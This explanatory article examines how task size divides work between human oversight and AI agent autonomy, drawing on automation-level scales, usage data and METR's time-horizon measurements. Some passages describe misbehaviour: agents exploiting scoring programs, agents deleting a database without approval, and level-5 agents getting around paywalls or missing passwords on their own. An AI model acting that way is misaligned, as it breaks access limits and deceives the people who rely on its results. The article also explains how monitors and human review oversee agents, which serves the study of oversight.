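# Task Size in AI Delegation: How It Divides Work Between Human Oversight and AI Autonomy

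## Task size, human time and AI horizon

Task size, or granularity, is the amount of work an AI system is given before a human next decides or checks something. It is usually measured by the time a skilled human would need to do the same work, so a "four-hour task" is one that would take that person four hours, however long the AI takes.

Task size became a practical matter with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic sells the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A chatbot answers and waits for the next question, whereas an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a row, so its user has to choose how much work to hand over at once. A handover is one round of assigning a piece of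 work and checking the result. A subgoal is an intermediate objective on the way to a larger goal, and a person or another AI can set it.

### One job at three sizes

Suppose a company wants to move its billing program from an old database to a new one. The job would take a skilled programmer forty hours, about four for each of the program's ten modules (customer records, invoices, refunds, monthly reports and so on). She has an AI agent to help her.

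In the line-by-line version, she picks out one query (a request the program sends to the database), asks the agent to rewrite it for the new system, reads the result, runs it and goes on to the next. She decides the order of work, the layout of the new tables and whether amounts of money keep two decimals or four, which leaves the agent to decide little more than how to phrase each query. Her checks are small and mostly easy because she knows what each query should return.

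When she delegates by module, she writes an instruction like "Make the invoice module run on the new database and keep the existing tests passing." The agent now chooses which queries to merge and which to rewrite from scratch. She still decides where one module ends and the next begins, which goes first, and what counts as finished. The agent returns several hundred changed lines and a test report. She reads some of the lines and relies on the tests for the rest.

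She can hand over the whole job in a sentence, or perhaps a page, telling the agent to move the program to the new database and lose no data. She sets the goal and some limits, then looks at the finished program. The agent divides the work, designs the tables, decides what to test, copies the data and, unless her limits rule it out, deletes the old database. In the line-by-line version, she would have seen the delete command before it ran. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, which calls for stricter controls than drafting an email does.

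### The handover count

A project of T hours, cut into pieces of h hours, needs T/h handovers. If a person takes c hours per handover to write the instruction and look over the result, the project takes c × T/h hours of her time. With c at fifteen minutes and T at forty hours, the totals are as follows.

| Size of each piece | Handovers | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 160 | 40 hours |
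| 1 hour | 40 | 10 hours |
| 4 hours (one module) | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 40 hours (the whole job) | 1 | 15 minutes |

If she delegates the work in fifteen-minute pieces, the agent saves her no time, because the handovers take as long as doing the work herself. Delegating it line by line takes even longer. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of burden delegation overhead, and they expect a "complexity floor" below which short, routine tasks should skip their elaborate delegation procedure.

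Most of the saving comes from the first increases in task size. Going from quarter-hour pieces to one-hour pieces frees thirty hours, while going from four-hour modules to the whole job frees two and a quarter. For a programmer with one migration to do, that last saving may not be worth much risk. It matters more to a programmer with an endless supply of projects. If she spent a forty-hour week only on handovers, she could run sixteen such projects in four-hour modules, or a hundred and sixty if she handed each over whole.

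The count is accurate only if every piece comes back right and a check takes fifteen minutes at any size. Neither is true of long tasks, because AI success rates fall as tasks get longer and larger results take longer to read. A full calculation has to include that extra reading and the work of redoing failed pieces. A person can also check the work and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent, participants tested the agent's work and looked it over, but not in a way that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal. In the billing program, such a defect might be a refund that the new database rounds differently, in a case that no existing test covers.

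### Size, approval, clock time and human time

People discussing AI agents tend to confuse four quantities: the size of the assigned task, how often the agent's actions need approval, how long the agent runs in wall-clock time, and how long the work would take a human.

The size of a task does not determine how often a person approves the agent's actions. The programmer can hand over the whole migration and still have the agent ask for her approval before every action. If the job takes 600 actions and she spends ten seconds on each, she spends a hundred minutes on approvals, and T/h does not count that time. She can also ask for a one-line change under full auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. In practice, large tasks do get less step-by-step attention. Anthropic used Claude to classify its own customers' traffic and found some form of human involvement in 87% of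 tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The common terms for a person's role in overseeing AI are "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human as in the loop if the process produces no output without her, and on the loop if it runs by default but she can stop or change it. For example, a programmer who must approve each command is in the loop, while one who watches the agent work, ready to interrupt, is on the loop.

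Baum and Laux point out that which label fits depends on the decision. In the module version, the programmer is in the loop for modules, since none enters the program without her acceptance, and at most on the loop for the lines inside them. The phrase "a human is in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which decisions. When she hands over the whole job and walks away, she influences the run mainly through limits she set beforehand, such as a rule against touching live customer data. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control.

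Clock time depends on how fast an agent works and how many agents run at once. In Anthropic's data, the median turn in Claude Code, from a user's message to the point where the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's staff and contractors use Codex, the company's coding agent. It found that the heaviest one percent of these users ran about 71 hours or more of agent time on an average day, which is possible because they ran several agents in parallel. These figures don't measure task size, since a fast agent might finish a module that would take a person four hours in ten minutes, and a slow one might spend an hour on a small fault.

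The migration remains forty hours of human work however the programmer divides it, and task size is the portion she delegates at once. Human time is an imprecise unit, though, because some people work faster than others. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times people on tasks it gives to AI agents. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need, since the people it times know much less about the task than a professional who does equivalent work day to day. The programmer who wrote the billing program would likely need less than forty hours.

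The 50% time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI ability, is also expressed in human time. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns against reading it as the time an AI can work independently, since AIs usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The note's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, is about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

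Anthropic compared a time horizon of nearly five hours with the 42 minutes it measured for the longest Claude Code turns, and concluded that people give models less latitude than they can handle. It also conceded that the two figures are not directly comparable, which weakens the conclusion considerably. The horizon is measured in human working time and the 42 minutes in machine running time, so a model might finish a five-hour human task within 42 minutes. A five-hour horizon also does not make the four-hour modules safe to hand over, because by definition the AI fails half of the tasks at its horizon. METR adds that some work, where reliability matters and checking is hard, needs success rates of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile.

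### Who splits the task

Tomašev and colleagues treat granularity as one axis along which delegation varies, separate from autonomy (how freely the recipient may choose how to do the sub-tasks) and monitoring (whether oversight is continuous, periodic or triggered by events). A request can set fine-grained or coarse-grained objectives, and a recipient given coarse ones may have to divide the task further itself.

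A coarse assignment leaves the AI to divide up the work. If the programmer does not decide whether invoices come before refunds, or whether the two belong together, the agent will. In task assignment, Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, where an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, where it has the authority to break up objectives and pursue subgoals. The handover count measures only the time the programmer saves by moving from the first to the second, not the decisions that pass to the agent.

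A person can hand over a large piece of work and still keep some of those decisions by writing them into the instruction. For example, forty hours of work with a page of steps attached is a large task with little autonomy. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how professionals specify long pieces of work, found that they wrote decisions into their instructions far more with AI than with people. They gave AI prescriptive instructions and human colleagues open-ended ones because they made different assumptions about the reasoning, knowledge and capacity of each.

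Current agents routinely split a task themselves when the instruction leaves that open. Anthropic's tips for Claude Code describe a command that interviews the user about a migration and then spreads the work over dozens or hundreds of agents, each of which tests its own changes. For still larger jobs, such as a migration across 500 files, Claude can write the script that coordinates the subagents, according to Anthropic's documentation. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) measured how many subagents coding agents create when they organise long tasks themselves. The average was 6.69 for easy tasks and 15.84 for hard ones, and on the benchmark with the longest tasks it rose from about 16 to about 68. The numbers varied by product, and Codex kept its groups small. These subagents don't add to the programmer's handovers, since she still gives one instruction and looks at one result.

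### Whether a middle size exists

The DeepMind framework implies both a lower and an upper limit on task size. Very small pieces aren't worth the overhead of delegating them. The upper limit comes from a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. If the result of a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. People and AI might settle on a size between these limits. In the billing program, that would probably be the module, provided each module has decent tests.

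*The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates 18,796 occupational tasks by how far an AI agent could take them over, and finds that the chance of a task being fully delegable peaks at about twelve minutes of human work. Very short tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity. Long tasks combine several steps, and a single step that needs a human prevents full delegation. But an AI model produced both the ratings and the task times in the same call, so the curve reflects the model's estimates, and no one has timed the tasks.

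People have been giving AI larger tasks. Among the individual Codex users whom Johnston and colleagues sampled, the share who sent at least one request worth eight or more hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated the hours from the text of the requests. Because a user needed only one large request to be counted, the typical request may have grown much less. Task size also varies within a session. The first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work, which fits a pattern of one large request followed by smaller corrections.

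Companies that sell agents encourage the larger handovers. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to find a task where they are the bottleneck and ask which parts they could hand off, including the check. If the agent checks its own work, c falls and the person has less reason to stop at the module.

It is unclear whether task size will settle at some middle level or whether cost will keep pushing it up until people hand over whole projects and check once at the end. Growth in task size would not by itself show that agents had become reliable enough for larger tasks, because tasks can also grow when people check less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people will check less carefully. It interprets decades of research on automation as showing that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that good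 checking requires.

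## Scales of autonomy: from ten levels of automation to five user roles

The automation research that Mitchell and colleagues interpret is much older than AI agents. Engineers who automated cockpits, control rooms and remotely operated vehicles had to decide how much to leave to the computer, and drew up scales to describe the options. Similar scales now appear in proposals for certifying AI agents and in the figures AI companies publish about their own research. These scales rank how person and machine share the work, which is related to task size but not the same thing.

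### Ten levels, then four functions

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. The table paraphrases the ten levels as later papers usually present them.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
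| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Suppose the next step for the agent in the billing migration is to delete the old database. At level 5 it cannot do so until the programmer agrees. At level 6 she has perhaps ten minutes to object, and at level 7 she finds out after the data is gone. Levels 7 and above differ only in what she learns afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

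The scale describes a single choice among actions, but a machine does a lot before and after that choice. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level, so a system has four levels instead of one. In the migration, an agent might on its own find every query in the program and predict which ones will break (high on the first two functions), propose a rewrite for the programmer to accept or reject (medium on the third), and apply the accepted rewrite everywhere (high on the fourth).

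The 2000 paper also proposes a way to choose the profile. The designer picks a provisional level for each function and considers how it would affect people's workload, understanding of the situation, skills, and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. By this method, high automation is easier to justify for the two information functions than for decisions where errors are dangerous.

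### When the automation fails

An attractive idea in this literature was that a middle level of automation would give most of the benefit while keeping the person involved enough to step in. Endsley and Kaber tested it in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task* (1999). Thirty people worked on a simulated radar display and had to deal with moving targets in time. The experimenters divided the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, in ten schemes ranging from manual control to full automation. At several points the automation failed and the participant had to take over.

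Automating implementation helped most while everything worked, but people relieved of that work recovered worse when the automation broke down. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and improved situation awareness (people's knowledge of what was going on), but raised performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Results in the middle of the scale therefore depended on which part of the task the two shared.

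In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later function or reaches a higher level within one. As the degree rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though somewhat less clearly, while situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely once automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that a designer can optimise for routine work or for failures, but not for both.

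If the same boundary held for AI agents, the programmer would cross it early. An agent that lists the queries likely to break is still on the analysis side. An agent told to fix the invoice module selects actions throughout, so a four-hour piece would be no safer in this respect than a forty-hour one. The analogy is limited because participants in such experiments had to rescue a running process quickly, whereas a programmer can usually reread a bad code change the next morning and reverse it. It fits best where an agent's action takes effect at once and cannot be undone, as with a deletion. The finding is disputed even for older kinds of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the pattern may not carry over from the laboratory to trained operators in a realistic nuclear control room.

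### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for agents built on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user. In their running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since late 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

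At level 1 the user is an operator. She breaks the request into steps, decides to read reports before looking for data, and does the searching herself. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, or completes a line of code. She controls the whole workflow because the agent acts only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion. The agent manages little alone, but it has the delicate task of recognising when a step depends on her preferences and stopping there.

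A collaborator, at level 2, shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly, adding and deleting steps. In the example, she has the agent read reports while she handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work in parallel, and when a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. She can see everything the agent does and take over any part at any time, for instance if it starts citing papers that do not exist. The agent has to do its share of the work and report honestly where it is stuck.

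At level 3, the agent takes over the subgoals and plans the work, while the user comments as a consultant. If she wants the data analysis left until she has seen the research questions, she says so and the agent rewrites the plan. She can pause the agent, ask it to redo a step, and comment on the growing document, but she may be unable to edit its output or take control. The agent's job is now harder because it must judge when to consult her and on what. A question about which literature to explore is useful early on but nearly useless once the report is written.

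At level 4 she is an approver. The agent plans and carries out the request, turning to her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, such as a missing password, or reaches a kind of consequential action that requires her consent. Her control is limited to a veto at those points and any say she had in choosing them. The agent handles everything in between, including recovering from its own mistakes and judging whether a particular action requires her consent.

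At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the log and press an emergency stop. The agent sets all the subgoals and cannot ask the user for help, so when it meets a paywall or lacks a password, it must find its own way around the problem or continue without access.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a framework for supply chains, traces the same progression by the stage of work the agent is mainly responsible for. The agent's main responsibility is execution at level 1, forming tasks at level 2, breaking down the goal at level 3, and interpreting the goal at levels 4 and 5. The human owns the goal throughout. In this framework, the agent begins to divide the work in the middle of the scale, well before the person stops being consulted. So a programmer who reviews every plan may still be reviewing a division of the work that she did not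 make.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" in these levels as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. A subagent could therefore be at level 1, with an AI directing it closely at every step and no human involved. Judging how much human oversight a system has would require knowing the level of each user-agent pair in the chain, especially the pair whose user is a person.

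### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A model that scores highly on benchmarks has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak model can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

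Some usage data supports this separation. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, whereas if capability were the only cause, they should have jumped with each new model. It suggested that experienced users' growing trust in the tool was one of several causes. The data also shows that users, as well as developers, influence the level of autonomy, within the range the product allows.

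Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between autonomy and results in a simulated beer distribution game, in which each company in a supply chain orders stock from the next one up. Companies further up the chain did better with more autonomous agents, and those nearer the customer did worse. They read this as evidence that autonomy and capability are separate dimensions. One simulated game is little evidence for such a general claim, but the result is a reason not to assume that a higher level of autonomy is better.

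A developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. But if a developer sets an incapable agent to level 4, the user will spend her time repairing its work. The levels worth using for a task depend on the agent's capability and the task's length.

Feng and colleagues propose applying the scale through autonomy certificates. A third-party body would examine an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and working environment. Other developers and agents could consult the certificate before connecting to the agent. The holder would need a new certificate if the agent or its environment changed significantly. To test an agent, Feng and colleagues suggest letting a person help it with benchmark tasks to find how much involvement it needs to succeed. The usual benchmarks measure only what an agent completes alone.

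Such a certificate would cap the user's role but not the size of the task. An agent allowed to work under an approver could go ten minutes or ten days between approvals, with very different chances of something going wrong. A certificate that also set a maximum task length would solve much of this problem, but it would give the certifier one more thing to measure.

### Rating real products

Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 commercial products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Feng is an author of both the scale and the ratings. The index covers 12 chat applications with agent features, 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The chat applications were rated at levels 1 to 3. The browser agents were rated at 4 or 5 and gave users few ways to intervene during a run. The business platforms were rated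 at 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent and at 3 to 5 once the agent was in use.

A customer on such a platform might work as an operator, specifying every step of an invoice-processing agent by hand, and then leave it to start by itself whenever an email arrives, so one person can have two roles toward the same product on the same day. The index also drew most of its information from public documents and correspondence with developers, so its ratings are a more reliable guide to what a product allows than to how people use it. Trumpler and colleagues make a related distinction between authority (which decisions an agent may take) and autonomy (how independently it takes them in practice).

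The index placed 13 products at the frontier of autonomy, but the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Buyers could often find out a product's level of autonomy, but rarely how it behaved at that level.

### Measuring how much of the work AI leads

Rating a whole product gives a range of levels, but AI companies have started to publish the share of work done at each level, which requires rating each piece of work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index takes its levels from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. That paper, modelled on O\*NET, the American database of occupations, lists over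 sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5. The table shows these levels beside the shares Anthropic reported for August 2026.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups or polishing | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | |
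| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | About two thirds |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | None |

Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that the share at level 4 was below 1% in February. The two-thirds figure follows from the published totals, since Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find the problem, decide what work it calls for, and build, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does that.

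Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels. Using separate graders avoids the bias of a model grading its own earlier judgement, but it doesn't remove any errors that all the Claude models share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

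The scale may make the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months look steeper than it was. Many tasks could have improved gradually within level 3 and crossed into level 4 at about the same time. The line between the two levels is blurry, because "close human direction" is hard to separate from supervision, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also split a task in two wherever it expected AI to automate the parts at different times, and dividing the work differently would give a different share from the same facts.

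METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. These findings are broadly what one would expect if most of the work were at level 3. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions.

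The phrase "the human supervises" also leaves open how closely. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, about 50 of which went to humans. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and the researchers who launch the agents also review the results. The definition of level 4 does not specify how many hours pass before a researcher does this.

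OpenAI measures the same kind of progress by task duration. In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition includes a task size, unlike Epoch AI's levels, but "under human direction" does not specify a level of autonomy.

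OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier estimated the hours and judged success, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Because the figure covers only successes, it doesn't show how often a person stepped in and the task still failed. Some interventions may also have been a matter of taste. OpenAI thinks agents still need significant human steering, and more of it as tasks get more complex. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

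Close watching would be difficult at this volume in any case. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If every researcher spent the whole day watching one agent at a time, together they would see about a third of the agents' running time.

The two companies' numbers cannot be ranked against each other. A six-hour task that a researcher corrects twice counts toward OpenAI's interventions but could still be level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where the human is expected to correct the work. A grader might put it at level 3 if the corrections were frequent and detailed.

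### Whether a level fixes a task size

The lowest and highest levels of these scales nearly determine task size. An operator has to invoke the agent for each step, which keeps the steps short, and an observer hands over the whole goal. The levels in between leave the size almost open. Suppose the programmer is a consultant (level 3) for the whole forty-hour migration. If the agent comes back to her after each module, she decides or checks something every four hours of human-equivalent work. If it consults her once about the plan and then builds, the next piece is nearly forty hours long.

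Level 4 doesn't fix the size of the task either, since its approval rules don't depend on how large the assignment is. A programmer who approves a one-line fix is at the same level as one who approves a finished migration. A usable description of a delegation would give at least the person's role and the hours between their decisions, as OpenAI's intervention figure partly does.

One product can also operate at several levels at once. Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most planning decisions and Claude makes most execution decisions. By the method of Parasuraman and colleagues, planning would have a low level of automation and execution a high one, and an average would not describe either accurately. The division of work also varies with the user, since Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows the subject well. Users can change how often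 the agent must ask for approval, sometimes within a session.

Trumpler and colleagues object to fixed levels for related reasons. They argue that discrete classes are too coarse, rest on subjective judgement and cannot reflect changes in a system over time. They propose a continuous score for each task, based on how the user delegates, consults and collaborates. If a programmer supervised the refund module closely and let the monthly reports run unattended, the two tasks would get different scores. The length of each task would still have to be reported with its score, because an agent left alone for ten minutes could get the same score as one left alone for a week.

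## METR's tests: how success falls as tasks get longer

A programmer deciding how much to hand over at once needs to know how an agent's chance of success changes with the length of the job. METR's tests are the main public evidence on this. METR derives the 50% time horizon from a curve that relates success to task length, and other researchers have fitted their own formulas to that curve. The formulas give similar results for tasks close to the horizon but differ widely for the short, very reliable tasks that a careful person would most want to delegate.

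### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks whose results a program can score. They come from two existing benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter software tasks, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One task is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without duplicating any. The instructions for this task run to 3,000 words, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), a critique in Gary Marcus's newsletter.

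METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

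The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

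A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by tdo (2025), gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

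METR also defines a single task strictly. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### Where the horizons stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 model then had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Within a year, the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

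The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where Opus 4.6's success drops below half. The model solved some of the hardest ones, which left little to set an upper limit, so a few results either way could move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

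METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, was published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The doubling time was about 3.6 months.

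The new suite adds longer tasks, easing the shortage that made the old estimates so imprecise. But most of its human completion times are estimates, so a "forty-hour task" may be one that nobody has timed. This matters less for the trend than for someone deciding whether to delegate a particular forty-hour job.

The update also included tasks that a program cannot score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at what METR called "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to show much about how fast models are improving at them.

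### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics of METR's chart mostly object to the tasks and to the human sample used to time them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The original paper had already listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks require no coordination with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

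METR largely concedes this point. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than paid work and reports that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It defends the trend by pointing to follow-up work that found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the task lengths themselves were very different.

The objection about the human sample is easier to test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks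 to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

*The latest AI scaling graph* objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Some statistical evidence supports this objection, at least for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A separate critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that METR's fitting method makes it almost certain that a model solving one extra task will appear to continue the trend.

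The largest gap is between METR's tasks and the work people give to agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from two AI companies to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the forecasts would be about three to four times higher than his estimates.

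OpenAI published its own breakdown in November 2026. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, so a programmer can't judge an agent's chances well from a task's length alone. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving stacks, the software that runs finished models for users.

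### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same small chance of failing in each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. The agent has to get through every minute to complete a task, so its chances of getting through each one multiply. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task of one length, it has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

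The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If T50 is the horizon and t the length of the task, the chance of success is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/T50).

An agent with a horizon of forty hours, the length of the billing migration, would complete the whole migration half the time. A four-hour module is a tenth of that horizon, so the agent would complete it 0.5^0.1, or 93%, of the time. It would complete a project twice the size of the migration 25% of the time.

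The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

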